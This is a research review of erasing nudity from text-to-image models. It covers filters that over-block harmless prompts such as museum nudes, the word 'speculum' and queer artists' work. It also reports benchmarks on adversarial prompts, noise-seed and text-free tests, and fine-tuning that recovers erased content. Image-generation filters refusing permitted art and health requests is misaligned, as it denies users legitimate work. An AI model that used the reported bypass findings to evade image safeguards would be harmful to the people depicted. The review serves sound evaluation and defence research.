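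*Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation* (Riccio, Curto and Oliver, 2024) provides the best evidence of excessive blocking. The researchers tried 161 prompts on each of five image generators, which blocked or restricted 24% of the 805 attempts. All five rejected every prompt that contained the word "nude", including one for visitors looking at a nude sculpture in a museum. Four rejected both "a breastfeeding baby" and a prompt for a pole dancer, while none rejected a prompt for a mafia boss. When the researchers asked for new versions of Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus* without using the word "nude", some of the generators produced naked figures, so the rule seems to have targeted the word more than the image. The researchers deliberately concentrated on stigmatised subjects, so the 24% is not a reliable estimate of how often the generators block prompts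 in ordinary use.

The same crude rules also restricted images related to women's health. The Intercept (2023) found that Midjourney drew antique stethoscopes but blocked the word "speculum", a basic gynaecological instrument. Bill Howe, an AI researcher at the University of Washington, told the reporters that developers were "just playing whack-a-mole" with words rather than deliberately censoring information about women's bodies.

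In *Un-Straightening Generative AI* (Taylor, DeVrio and colleagues, 2025), 13 queer artists used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 and GPT-4 over five weeks. DALL-E 3 rejected 401 of their 2,092 prompts, or 19%, though many of the artists were trying to find its limits. One couldn't get a proper sphinx, which has bare breasts, and wrote an apology to the dead painter Gustave Moreau. Another argued that blocking the erotic would "block off a huge portion of existence" and exclude queer people in particular. A third asked for "intimacy" 24 times. The service refused five times, and none of the pictures it produced showed a same-sex couple. One artist who complained of the model's insistence on decency still said he could think of plenty of things he wouldn't want such systems used for.

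In The Fuller Project's *‘Thanks to AI, the censorship is faster and frankly, more ridiculous’*, sex educators make a related complaint that Instagram's automated moderation removes or hides their work. Paige Collings of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, says a censor who once had to go door to door taking down Pride flags can now program an algorithm to remove all of them. Hyperallergic's *Meta's Anti-Nudity Algorithms Go After AI Artists* reports that such moderation also catches pictures by artists who work with AI that are clearly unreal and barely resemble bodies.

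Nearly all of this evidence concerns filters, many of them several years old, and a company can correct a filter quickly, for example by allowing "nude" in a prompt about a museum. The objection is stronger against a change to the model itself, because an artist then cannot get the picture back by explaining its purpose. Artnet News' *A Top A.I. Art Generator's Latest Version Prohibits Mimicking Work* records early complaints of "censorship" about Stable Diffusion 2.0, which made it harder to imitate living artists as well as to produce explicit pictures. Users could still train nudity back in, as the company's founder pointed out. That helps artists with the skill and equipment to do so, but also everybody the filter was meant to stop.

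"Prior restraint" is a loose description of most concept erasure. The First Amendment, which protects free speech in the United States, restricts the government, so a company that chooses not to sell a tool for drawing nudes has not violated it. The amendment becomes relevant when a state requires the erasure. FIRE, an American free-speech organisation, treats a generated image as protected unless it falls into a recognised exception such as defamation, for which the victim can already sue. But *Intentionally Unintentional: GenAI Exceptionalism and the First Amendment* (2025) calls the protection of AI outputs unsettled.

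### Clear cases and reasonable effort

A concept can have vague edges and still have clear examples. People can recognize a close-up of a sex act from a pornographic website as pornography without defining exactly what counts as pornography. Bogen and colleagues accept something like this when they single out non-consensual intimate imagery and CSAM as candidates for removal.

A lawsuit in Minnesota shows how people can agree about the worst cases and still disagree about where the boundary lies. In May 2026 the state banned AI "nudification", the making of fake nude pictures of real people, by 197 votes to 1. Elon Musk's company xAI sued. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office reported in *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (2026) that a federal judge refused to suspend the law in September, noting that xAI did not dispute the state's interest in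 curbing such pictures. According to the Free Speech Center, xAI objected that the law covers pictures to which the person consented, that its definition of an "intimate part" includes body parts people routinely show in public, and that it does not protect companies that try in good faith to comply. In October an appeals court temporarily blocked the law, as MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

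Defenders can also reply that suppression doesn't have to be perfect. The Attorney General's Office cites an estimate that xAI's Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. A safeguard that stopped nine in ten would still have let through a terrible 300,000, but it would have prevented 2.7 million.

How much a reduction helps depends on who is asking. Suppose that an edit lowers the chance of an explicit picture from 20% to 1% per attempt. Somebody who makes one picture by accident is 20 times safer. Somebody who wants an explicit picture and tries 100 times still has a chance of

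$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

if the attempts are independent. Bogen and colleagues are right that suppression offers no guarantee, but a parent may gain a lot from it anyway.

The law often accepts imperfect measures too. Bogen and colleagues cite a 2019 ruling by the European Union's highest court on search results that people had asked Google to remove. The court required measures that "effectively prevent or, at the very least, seriously discourage" users in the EU from finding those results, but did not necessarily require Google to delete the underlying data. They recommend that policymakers also ask whether a developer made reasonable best efforts. Policymakers do not always do so, as xAI's complaint about good faith suggests, and American copyright law can impose heavy penalties.

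These replies answer the argument from vagueness in clear cases. If a developer promises only to suppress pictures of sex acts, other people can check the promise, and disputes about Botticelli's nudes don't affect it. A picture's purpose also matters less in clear cases, since most countries prohibit sexual images of children regardless of purpose. The lack of a standard to measure against and the free-expression objection have most force for nude art, sex education and other borderline material. Non-consensual imagery is harder to place, because the person pictured may know they didn't consent when nobody else can tell from the image.

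The other mismatches apply to clear cases as well. A model can combine innocent pictures into something that everyone would call pornography, and a prompt can supply what the training data lacked. The reply that appeals to clear cases therefore works better for outputs than for training data. A developer can block the obvious pornography a model produces and leave the disputed pictures alone. Deleting only the obvious pornography from the training data is less effective, because the model can still learn how to draw it from the nudes, swimwear and anatomical drawings that remain.

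## Whether erasure removes a concept or hides it, and what else it removes

Gandikota and colleagues described erasure as taking a concept out of a model's parameters, but it counts as suppression under Bogen and colleagues' division. Which description is right depends on what an edit does inside the model. If the model has only lost the link between the word "nudity" and pictures of naked people, it can still generate those pictures, and the edit has only suppressed the concept. This matters most for models with open weights, because people who have downloaded one can look for other ways to produce the same pictures.

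In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two possibilities. In "guidance-based avoidance", the model steers away from the concept when a prompt asks for it but keeps the underlying knowledge. In "destruction-based removal", the model becomes unlikely to produce pictures of the concept whatever the input. An ordinary test can't tell these apart, because in both cases a request for a dog may produce a picture of something else. In tests on ten objects and three art styles, the erasure methods ESD and UCE behaved like avoidance. Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, who helped create both methods, co-wrote the paper.

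Researchers have recovered erased content from many edited models. How much content remains, and how hard it is to recover, varies with the erasure method and the test.

### Two benchmarks and their rankings

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark*, tested seven methods on Stable Diffusion 1.5 using 33 concepts: ten celebrities, ten artistic styles, ten pieces of intellectual property such as Mickey Mouse, and three kinds of NSFW content. Each concept has 16,000 prompts. A language model wrote about 10,000 of them, another 5,000 are translations into five European languages, and a program optimised the last 1,000 to bring the concept back.

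The benchmark measures whether the target disappears, whether pictures still look good, how well they match their prompts, whether related concepts survive, how the model handles other languages and hostile prompts, and what computing resources the edit needs. Three of the methods have not come up before. AC trains the model to draw a substitute for the target, Selective Amnesia adapts a technique from continual learning, and Receler adds a small trained module to the model and uses hostile prompts in its training.

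| Method | NSFW pictures, ordinary prompts | NSFW pictures, hostile prompts | Related concepts still drawn | Average rank, all concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 64.7% | 79.6% | 60.9% | – |
| UCE | 60.3% | 78.0% | 57.1% | 2.8 |
| Receler | 27.2% | 38.9% | 32.7% | 3.3 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion | 33.9% | 50.6% | 54.1% | 3.7 |
| AC | 43.8% | 58.8% | 45.3% | 3.7 |
| ESD | 34.3% | 47.6% | 12.4% | 4.0 |
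| MACE | 34.4% | 36.0% | 13.3% | 4.9 |
| Selective Amnesia | 32.7% | 44.7% | 9.7% | 5.7 |

The first three columns cover only NSFW concepts. UCE has the best average rank even though it barely reduced NSFW content. It ranks first for image quality, prompt matching and related concepts, partly because it changes so little, and the average gives each of these as much weight as removing the target. The overall ranking is therefore a poor guide for a developer who wants to stop a model from producing pornography.

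All seven methods did much better on celebrities, whose faces appeared in fewer than 10% of the pictures after erasure. Moon and colleagues suspect that NSFW content is harder to erase because so many different words can lead to it. With prompts translated into other languages, MACE produced slightly more NSFW pictures than the unedited model, 35.4% against 32.2%.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared 13 methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, looking only at nudity, violence and horror. They took 5,637 prompts from four collections, including I2P. Three people labelled the unedited model's 8,015 pictures and judged 42.3% of them NSFW, and the team used these labels to choose an automatic detector for the comparison. The score for each method is the erasure proportion

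$$EP = \frac{N_{\text{original}} - N}{N_{\text{original}}}$$

where $N_{\text{original}}$ and $N$ are the numbers of unsafe pictures before and after the edit. If a model goes from 400 unsafe pictures to 100, the score is 75%. A negative score means that the edit made things worse, as both versions of ESD did on one of the collections.

In the table, "negative prompts" means Stable Diffusion's built-in option for steering images away from a list of words. SelfD learns a steering direction from safe pictures, and SPM adds a small module that does little when a prompt seems far from the target concept.

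| Method | Fewer NSFW pictures, ordinary prompts | Less nudity, hostile prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Latent Diffusion, maximum | 91.8% | 93.9% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, strong | 80.2% | 51.5% |
| Negative prompts | 71.7% | 6.0% |
| AdvUnlearn | 70.6% | 92.1% |
| SalUn | 64.0% | 73.7% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion, medium | 58.4% | 3.0% |
| SelfD | 55.5% | 9.6% |
| MACE | 33.5% | 91.9% |
| AC | 29.0% | 4.0% |
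| UCE | 26.1% | 49.5% |
| ESD-x | 7.9% | 10.9% |
| SPM | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| ESD-u | 5.4% | 44.3% |

Chen and colleagues call AdvUnlearn the most robust method, although Safe Latent Diffusion at its maximum setting did slightly better in their results. They consider steering methods like Safe Latent Diffusion unsuitable for open models because users can disable them.

The two benchmarks give conflicting results for ESD and UCE. On the same measure, Moon and colleagues' figures give a reduction in NSFW pictures of 47% for ESD and 7% for UCE, whereas Chen and colleagues found 5% for ESD-u and 26% for UCE. ESD-u's reductions in the early nudity tests had reached 92%. Much of the gap probably comes from the choice of words to erase. For the ordinary prompts, Chen and colleagues gave each text-based method 14 words to erase at once, including "nudity", "corpse" and "distorted face", and they suspect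 ESD's settings need adjusting for each concept. For the hostile prompts, they used versions edited for a single theme, and ESD-u did far better. A score for ESD therefore reflects the words and settings used as much as the method itself.

### Training the text encoder to resist

AdvUnlearn, which came second among the 13 methods on hostile prompts for nudity, includes such prompts in its training to teach the model to resist them. It changes the text encoder and not the image network. Several researchers now prefer to change the text encoder because information about a concept seems to be concentrated in a few parts of it but spread widely through the image network.

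Erasure resists attacks well as long as attackers use only prompts. Ahn and Jung, in *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, tested four sets of hostile prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5. On average, 78.0% of the prompts succeeded against the unedited model and 1.44% against the model edited with AdvUnlearn.

Their own method, Distorting Embedding Space (DES), moves the vectors of unsafe prompts to safe places. For each unsafe prompt, the program finds the safe prompt whose vector $s^*$ is least similar to it. It then subtracts the direction $n$ of the word "nudity":

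$$t = s^* - \kappa\,\frac{n}{\|n\|}$$

The number $\kappa$ sets how far the target $t$ moves. If $s^*$ is (3, 1), "nudity" points along (0, 1) and $\kappa$ is 2, the target is (3, −1), which points slightly away from nudity. Training takes 90 seconds and moves the unsafe prompt's vector towards $t$, keeps safe prompts close to their old vectors, and gives the word "nudity" nearly the same vector as an empty prompt.

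DES lowered the average attack success rate on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 0.52%. On FLUX.1, a newer model, the rate was 56.4% before editing. Ahn and Jung report 9.47% with DES in their summary, though their detailed results average 8.86%. Attackers with full access to the Stable Diffusion model did better. The most effective attack succeeded in 18.3% of attempts against DES and 19.7% against AdvUnlearn.

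Farashah, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TEA*, pair each sexual prompt with a harmless version, such as the same woman in a garden wearing a summer dress. A second network, the discriminator, learns to tell the two kinds of prompt apart from the text encoder's output, while the encoder learns to make them indistinguishable. The researchers prove a limit on the nudity that remains:

$$R_{\text{nude}} \le R_{\text{safe}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d$$

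Here $R_{\text{nude}}$ is the chance that the edited model draws nudity for a sexual prompt, and $R_{\text{safe}}$ is the chance for a harmless one. The distance $d$ is twice the largest difference that any classifier of a given kind can achieve between the share of sexual prompts it flags and the share of harmless ones. For example, if the best classifier flags 15% of the sexual prompts and 5% of the harmless ones, $d$ is 0.2. If harmless prompts produce nudity 1% of the time, sexual prompts can then produce it at most 11% of the time.

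The proof covers only prompts that resemble those in the two groups. An attacker may choose very different ones, so robustness has to be tested by experiment. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, three sets of hostile prompts succeeded against TEA in 1.14% of attempts, compared with 1.18% for DES, 1.38% for AdvUnlearn and 92.6% for the unedited model.

DES did much worse when Farashah and colleagues applied it to Stable Diffusion 3.5. It reduced the success rate only from 42.8% to 24.9%, while TEA reduced it to 7.5%. One likely reason is that newer models combine several text encoders, so a concept blocked in one can still get through another. The researchers may also have tuned DES less carefully than TEA, their own method.

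Scoring choices can matter as much as the model. On the same set of hostile prompts, Ahn and Jung report a success rate of 33.3% against UCE, while Farashah and colleagues report 75.5%. Farashah's team lowered the nudity detector's threshold for that set, so it counted more pictures as successes. The two teams also used slightly different versions of Stable Diffusion.

### Tests without a prompt

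AdvUnlearn, DES and TEA don't change the image network, so it keeps whatever it had learned about naked bodies. These methods suppress the concept by design, and their protection lasts only as long as users keep the edited text encoder.

Evidence about the image network has to come from tests that don't depend on words. Xiang and colleagues used one that gives the model no text and checks whether it can still produce the erased content. The unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 did so in 42.4% of cases. After erasure, the rate was 39.0% for ESD, 41.5% for UCE, 43.2% for MACE, 44.9% for AdvUnlearn and 47.5% for SalUn. These percentages are consistent with a set of 118 cases, so the methods would differ by only a few pictures. SalUn had the highest rate in this test, even though none of the six attacks that used prompts or altered word vectors recovered any nudity from it.

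These results strongly suggest that most erasure hides the concept rather than removing it. Running the same test on a model trained without nudity would be a useful control. If the test succeeded there too, its success on edited models would be weaker evidence of what the edit had left behind.

Xiang and colleagues also offer a method, VisualErase, that targets the image network directly. They took 109 pictures of naked people and made a copy of each with clothes painted on. During training, the program adds noise to the original picture and teaches the network to predict the noise that would lead to the clothed copy instead:

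$$\epsilon_{\text{target}} = \frac{z_t - a_t\, z_{\text{clothed}}}{b_t}$$

Here $z_t$ is the noisy original, and $a_t$ and $b_t$ are the weights of the picture and the noise at step $t$. For example, suppose each image is a single number, with $z_t$ = 2.7, the clothed copy = 1, $a_t$ = 0.8 and $b_t$ = 0.6. The target is (2.7 − 0.8)/0.6, or about 3.17. Subtracting that much noise and rescaling gives (2.7 − 0.6 × 3.17)/0.8 ≈ 1, the value of the clothed copy.

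The network learns this target both with the prompt and without one, and training without the prompt accounts for most of the erasure. When the researchers erased Van Gogh's style by training only with the prompt, the text-free test still recovered it in 66% of cases. The rate was 2% when they trained only without the prompt, and zero when they did both. It was also zero for nudity, although the model sometimes achieved this by drawing a blur over the body.

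VisualErase is the best evidence so far that an edit can affect more than a concept's link to words. But some of its developers also created the text-free test, and they tried only attacks that predated the method. SalUn had resisted the other six attacks just as well as VisualErase and failed only the text-free test.

### Concepts that return after ordinary fine-tuning

People often download a model to fine-tune it, or train it a little further on their own pictures. In *Unstable Unlearning* (2024), Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues found that this can undo an erasure even when nobody intends it to. They used seven methods to erase concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.1, then fine-tuned each edited model on random pictures of a similar type that left out the erased concept. For example, they fine-tuned a model that had forgotten 100 celebrities on pictures of other celebrities.

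| Method | Erased celebrities, before and after fine-tuning | Unsafe content, before and after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| ESD | 14% → 95% | 55% → 84% |
| EraseDiff | 0% → 69% | 32% → 88% |
| SalUn | 36% → 94% | 84% → 87% |
| MACE | 4% → 39% | 28% → 32% |
| UCE | 0.1% → 0.4% | 65% → 67% |

These results are for version 1.4. "Unsafe content" here means self-harm, hate, violence and harassment, so the figures are only indirect evidence about nudity. UCE looks extremely stable partly because it had erased so little unsafe content that not much could return. Its celebrity result is more impressive. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest that the edit is harder to disturb because UCE maps a name directly to something more general, such as "a person".

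Erased objects sometimes reappeared in response to prompts that didn't mention them. After cars had been erased from one model and it had been fine-tuned on other objects, a prompt for an aeroplane produced a car. A model from which nudity had been erased might likewise produce a nude from an innocent prompt, though the researchers observed this only with objects.

To explain why concepts return, they analysed a simplified, linear diffusion model. Call the directions that represent the erased concept $C$. During fine-tuning, the push that the model receives in those directions is at least

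$$\|P_C \nabla\| \ge 2\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\sqrt{\gamma}$$

where $\alpha_t$ measures how much of the picture remains under the noise at step $t$, and $\gamma$ is the overlap between $C$ and the directions in which the new pictures push the model. If each is a single direction and they meet at 60 degrees, $\gamma$ is 0.25. With $\alpha_t = 0.75$ the push is then at least 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5. Only when the directions are at right angles does the limit fall to zero. Pictures of clothed people presumably share a good deal with pictures of naked ones, so some push back towards nudity is hard to avoid.

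The proof assumes that the erasure left nothing in the directions $C$, so a concept's return doesn't by itself show that the model had retained it. The model might be learning it from scratch. The filtered model of Friedrich and colleagues, which had never trained on the pictures their detector flagged, also produced more unsafe pictures after fine-tuning on harmless ones. An unusually fast or complete return points to hidden knowledge. A jump from 14% to 95% for particular celebrities is hard to explain otherwise, since the new pictures did not show their faces.

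*Towards Irreversible Machine Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes training the model to memorise substitutes for the unwanted content instead of only forgetting it, and reports better resistance to deliberate relearning. Anyone who publishes a fine-tuned model would still be wise to test it again, whatever the original developer promised.

### What else disappears

A model may do well on nudity tests because it avoids drawing people. In *SafeRedir*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked edited models for naked people and checked whether the pictures still contained a person, as they should if the edit only adds clothes. A person appeared in 90% of MACE's pictures, 83% of UCE's, 79% of ESD's, 77% of AdvUnlearn's and 61% of Receler's. Receler had removed NSFW content best in Moon and colleagues' benchmark, and some of that success may come from leaving people out.

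Erasing nudity can also impair a model's ability to draw ordinary anatomy. Chen and colleagues compared how much each method reduced exposed breasts, genitals and buttocks with how much it reduced feet, armpits and bellies. The medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion was the most selective, reducing the first group by 12 percentage points more than the second. SalUn reduced the second group by 6 points more than the first. The researchers think that training SalUn on nude pictures taught the model to associate the entire body with nudity. Their measure also counts every exposed breast as a target, so a model would score better if it could no longer draw breastfeeding.

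Total detection counts can make the same damage look like an improvement. On the I2P prompts, Ahn and Jung used DES to reduce detected body parts from 851 to 16, but 482 of the original detections were feet, bellies and armpits, and DES removed 97% of those. Bare feet may be unwelcome in some of these pictures, but a developer who only wanted to prevent pornography is unlikely to count the removal of every foot as a success.

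Erasure also affects neighbouring concepts. Moon and colleagues tested this by prompting the edited models to draw the 100 words that CLIP places closest to each target. For NSFW targets, ESD reduced the success rate from 61% to 12%. Erasing a harmless concept can also damage others. Before editing, the model drew a recognisable banana in eight of ten attempts, but after ESD erased Pikachu, it managed only two. With MACE it managed four, some of them in the wrong colour, apparently because erasing Pikachu had also removed yellow.

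Erasure seems to do less damage to unrelated concepts. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that erasing "nudity" had little effect on most of the everyday objects it tested, and that the damage was mainly to concepts related in meaning. The exceptions were a bell tower and an oboe, which the model already drew badly. This fits the results on anatomy, since bodies and clothing are closely related to nudity.

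Erasing a concept from a model can damage related concepts and still leave part of the target concept in place. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) argues that anyone who erases "car" should also test narrower concepts such as "red car". In its experiments, some models still generated couch-like and bear-like objects after an edit meant to erase all couches and teddy bears at once.

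More thorough removal usually does more damage to unrelated concepts. In object tests by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, optimised inputs recovered the erased object in 71% of pictures after UCE but in fewer than 1% after gradient ascent, which trains the model to get the target wrong. A classifier recognised unrelated objects in 75% of pictures after UCE but in only 52% after gradient ascent.

Image-quality scores such as FID, where lower is better, can miss such losses because a model can produce convincing images that don't match the prompt. In Xiang and colleagues' nudity tests, MACE improved FID from 14.0 to 12.8, but its score for matching prompts fell from 26.6 to 24.2. With the 14 words that Chen and colleagues used, both scores worsened sharply for MACE, to an FID of 51.2 and a matching score of 16.4, the worst of the methods they tested.

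### What a low score can show

Because the starting noise is random, the same prompt can produce a clothed person once and a naked one the next time. Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues (2026), in *Weeding Out Bad Seeds*, took prompts that had given clean pictures from edited models and changed only the starting noise, without attacking the models. The erased concept came back in up to 55% of the new pictures, depending on the method. Benchmarks that generate one picture per prompt can therefore make a model look safer than it is.

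Some researchers think that erasure training spends too much effort on starting points that were already harmless. They weight each starting point by a detector's confidence that the resulting picture contains the concept, divided by the average confidence. If four starting points have confidences of 0.9, 0.1, 0 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the weights are 3.6, 0.4, 0 and 0, so nearly all the training goes to the first. Adding this weighting to four existing methods reduced the return of nudity from new starting points by 67% on average. The weighting still relies on the detector to recognise what should be removed.

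A model can pass every test and still sometimes produce nudity. If it has a 1% chance of doing so at each attempt, it will pass 300 independent attempts about 5% of the time, since $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. Passing all 300 is therefore reasonable evidence that the rate is below 1% for similar prompts and random starting points. It isn't evidence that the rate is that low for hostile prompts, prompts in other languages or a fine-tuned copy of the model.

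To show that a concept has been removed, researchers need to show more than that the model rarely generates it. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues suggest that an erased model should never generate the concept and should keep no trace of it. This standard is too strict for nudity, since even a model trained on filtered pictures can combine elements of harmless ones into a nude. A fairer standard is comparison with a model that never trained on the concept. Researchers would test both models in the same way, with and without prompts, and then give them the same fine-tuning. If the erased model recovered the concept sooner than the other model learned it, some of the old knowledge must have survived.

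Researchers could run this comparison now with a clearly defined concept such as garbage trucks. For nudity, they would first have to decide which pictures to leave out of the comparison model's training data.

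## Whether automatic detectors can stand in for a definition

Most researchers use a detector, usually NudeNet, to determine what counts as nudity. For example, *EGLOCE* (2026), a paper on steering images during generation, counts an attack as successful if NudeNet finds nudity in the resulting image. "Nudity" in such results means whatever NudeNet flags. This lets researchers avoid defining pornography, but it works only if the detector's mistakes are tolerable and people would broadly accept its classifications.

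### How NudeNet decides

NudeNet looks for body parts. For each one it finds, it returns a label, which also says whether the part is covered or exposed, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. Gandikota and colleagues used a version with 16 labels and counted nine of the exposed parts. Researchers choose a list of parts $L$ and a threshold $\tau$. If $s_b(x)$ is the highest score for part $b$ in picture $x$, the picture counts as nude when

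$$\max_{b \in L} s_b(x) \ge \tau$$

The list and the threshold can each change a published result. In an invented example, a researcher generates 1,000 pictures with a model before an edit and 1,000 after it.

| What NudeNet finds (invented counts) | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Breasts, genitals or buttocks, score of 0.6 or more | 100 | 10 |
| Breasts, genitals or buttocks, score from 0.45 to 0.6 | 20 | 30 |
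| Only bellies, armpits or feet, score of 0.6 or more | 180 | 130 |
| None of these | 700 | 830 |

If the researcher counts only breasts, genitals and buttocks and sets the threshold at 0.6, the number of pictures counted as nude falls from 100 to 10, or by 90%. With a threshold of 0.45, it falls from 120 to 40, or by 67%. With a threshold of 0.6 and bellies, armpits and feet added to the list, it falls from 280 to 140, or by 50%.

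Something similar happened with real pictures in *ScaleErasure* (2026), which gives NudeNet's count for each body part. On an autoregressive image generator, UCE reduced the total from 1,042 to 646. The whole reduction came from armpits, bellies and feet, which made up 711 of the original detections. Detections of other body parts rose slightly, from 331 to 358. ESD-u reduced the count by about 72% whether or not those three parts were counted.

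Settings also differ between benchmarks. *Rethinking Negative Prompting for Concept Suppression* (2024) uses an older version of NudeNet and counts four body parts as nudity for one set of hostile prompts, but uses a newer version and six parts for three other sets. The longer list adds buttocks and male breasts, so a man in swimming trunks can count as nude on those three sets but not on the first. The paper uses a threshold of 0.45 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.6 for FLUX.1. It copies these settings from earlier work and applies the same ones to every method in a table, which helps readers compare methods within a table but not across tables. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* uses a threshold of 0.8 because NudeNet raises too many false alarms at lower ones.

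### Missed nudes and false alarms

Researchers disagree about whether NudeNet flags too little or too much. When Liu and colleagues tested it on generated pictures, 99.6% of the pictures it flagged were nude, but it found only 57% of the nudes. On real pictures it found about half. Even when the team chose pictures in which the nudity was easy to recognise, NudeNet found an exposed body part in only 58% to 73% of them, depending on the source.

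Xiang and colleagues had the opposite problem. With a threshold of 0.45, NudeNet counted two attacks on their edited model as successful in 19.5% and 30.5% of cases. Their own check, which counts only pictures that show recognisable explicit anatomy, found no successes for either attack. They say that skin-coloured or censored areas can set off NudeNet. The evaluator did not know which model had made each picture, which makes the check more credible. However, in the team's test on 83 pictures, it missed 4 of 19 nudes, though it raised no false alarms. The attacks' true success rates may therefore be slightly above zero.

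Both teams could be right, because the share of flags that are mistakes depends on how many of the pictures are nudes. Liu and colleagues' figures imply that NudeNet wrongly flagged about 0.24% of the harmless generated pictures. If a model produced 1,000 nudes among 10,000 pictures, NudeNet would, at the same error rates, correctly flag about 569 nudes and wrongly flag about 22 harmless pictures. If an edit then cut the number of nudes to 10, NudeNet would correctly flag about 6 of them and wrongly flag about 24 harmless pictures. Four fifths of the remaining flags would be mistakes, and the number of flags would have fallen by 95% while the number of nudes fell by 99%.

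The problem is probably worse in practice, because an edited model may produce many pictures of lightly dressed people, which are harder to classify than ordinary harmless images. Farashah and colleagues edited FLUX.1's text encoders, then looked at pictures that NudeNet had flagged. The people were clothed, and the detector had reacted to shoulders, midriffs and upper chests.

An overall accuracy figure can hide these problems. In the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, NudeNet's nudity labels matched the human labels for 81.8% of the pictures. Only 16% of the pictures showed nudity, so a detector that never flagged anything would have been right 84% of the time. NudeNet is still more useful than such a detector because it finds some of the nudity.

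### Judges that follow a written policy

Vision-language models, which process pictures and text together, are an alternative to searching for body parts. A researcher describes in words what to look for, and the model judges whether the picture shows it. Chen and colleagues settled on such a model, which they found more accurate than the alternatives. They asked it whether each picture showed anything on a list of keywords, and counted the picture if the probability of "yes" was above 0.5.

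Other detectors check a picture against a written policy. LlavaGuard rates the picture as safe or unsafe and assigns it to one of nine categories, while ShieldGemma gives it a score for each of several policies. In principle, such a detector can take the setting into account, so a doctor's examination need not count as pornography. A developer can also change the policy by rewording the instructions, without collecting thousands of new examples.

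Farashah and colleagues ran NudeNet and LlavaGuard on the same FLUX.1 pictures from before and after their TEA edit. The table shows how often each detector classified an attack as successful.

| Set of hostile prompts | Model | NudeNet | LlavaGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMA | Unedited | 67.9% | 11.5% |
| MMA | After TEA | 12.2% | 0.3% |
| Ring-A-Bell | Unedited | 72.2% | 46.8% |
| Ring-A-Bell | After TEA | 48.1% | 16.5% |
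| P4D | Unedited | 58.7% | 20.7% |
| P4D | After TEA | 13.2% | 0.8% |

For the unedited model on MMA, the choice of detector changes the result by a factor of almost six. It also changes how effective the edit appears: on Ring-A-Bell, TEA removed a third of the nudity as measured by NudeNet and about two thirds as measured by LlavaGuard. Farashah and colleagues think LlavaGuard suits these pictures better because it doesn't rate a picture unsafe just for showing bare skin on a clothed person. That seems right for shoulders, but LlavaGuard might also let through nudity that it doesn't classify as sexual. Its lower numbers could come from a more permissive rule as well as from fewer mistakes, and only human labels for the same pictures could show how much each contributed.

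*Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) compared the detectors LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma with people trained to apply a safety policy, using 1,000 pairs of a generated picture and its prompt. By majority vote, the trained raters judged 24% of the pairs unsafe, compared with 25% for ShieldGemma and 34% for LlavaGuard. Despite these similar totals, the three disagreed on 40% of the pairs. They agreed that 51% were safe and 9% were unsafe. In the sexually explicit category, they disagreed on 134 of 300 pairs.

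The researchers chose these pairs because earlier raters had disagreed on them, so judges would agree far more often on ordinary pictures. But a developer mostly needs a definition for the difficult pictures.

### Artistic nudes and women's bodies

Art is a good test of detectors because many artworks contain the body parts they look for. *An Art-centric perspective on AI-based content moderation of nudity* (Riccio, Curto and colleagues, 2024) tested three classifiers that sort pictures into safe and unsafe: an older version of NudeNet that judges the whole picture instead of listing body parts, OpenNSFW2, which uses Yahoo's model, and Private Detector, from the dating app Bumble.

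| Share classified as unsafe | NudeNet (older version) | OpenNSFW2 | Private Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| 143 contemporary artworks censored on social media | 34.7% | 47.9% | 21.5% |
| 3,173 nudes from the online collection WikiArt | 8.0% | 35.8% | 7.4% |
| 3,043 pornographic pictures from Reddit | 95.8% | 94.7% | 72.2% |

Private Detector flagged the least art but missed more than a quarter of the pornography, so it seems more permissive about nudity in general. All three classifiers rated 55 of the censored artworks safe and 5 unsafe, but they disagreed on the other 83. Style also seemed to affect their ratings. All three flagged 11 of 53 paintings by Zinaida Serebriakova, compared with 3 of 54 by Amedeo Modigliani.

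Further training on WikiArt nudes and pornography helped the classifiers only with similar pictures. They then classified more than 95% of those correctly, but recognised only about 60% of the censored contemporary works as safe. Riccio and colleagues suspect that the picture alone may not contain enough information to distinguish artistic nudity from pornography.

They had more success when they used CLIP to compare each picture with five phrases for pornography, including "Obscene Nudity", and five for art, such as "Nude Portraiture". This correctly classified 84.7% of the censored works and 97.9% of the WikiArt nudes, but only 82.8% of the pornography. None of the pornographic pictures it missed showed intercourse, and most showed women in refined poses and lighting. Well-photographed pornography might therefore easily pass as art.

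The error rates depend on how the researchers defined pornography. They labelled everything by an artist as safe and everything from 15 pornographic Reddit forums as unsafe. They acknowledge that this is too simple and that some artists deliberately blur the line between art and pornography. Someone who considers a few of the censored photographs pornographic would count those false alarms as correct detections.

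Riccio and colleagues also found that two of the classifiers flagged pictures of women more often than pictures of men. Among the WikiArt nudes, NudeNet flagged 8.3% of the pictures of women and 5.5% of those of men, and Private Detector flagged 7.7% and 4.5%. OpenNSFW2 flagged about 35% of each.

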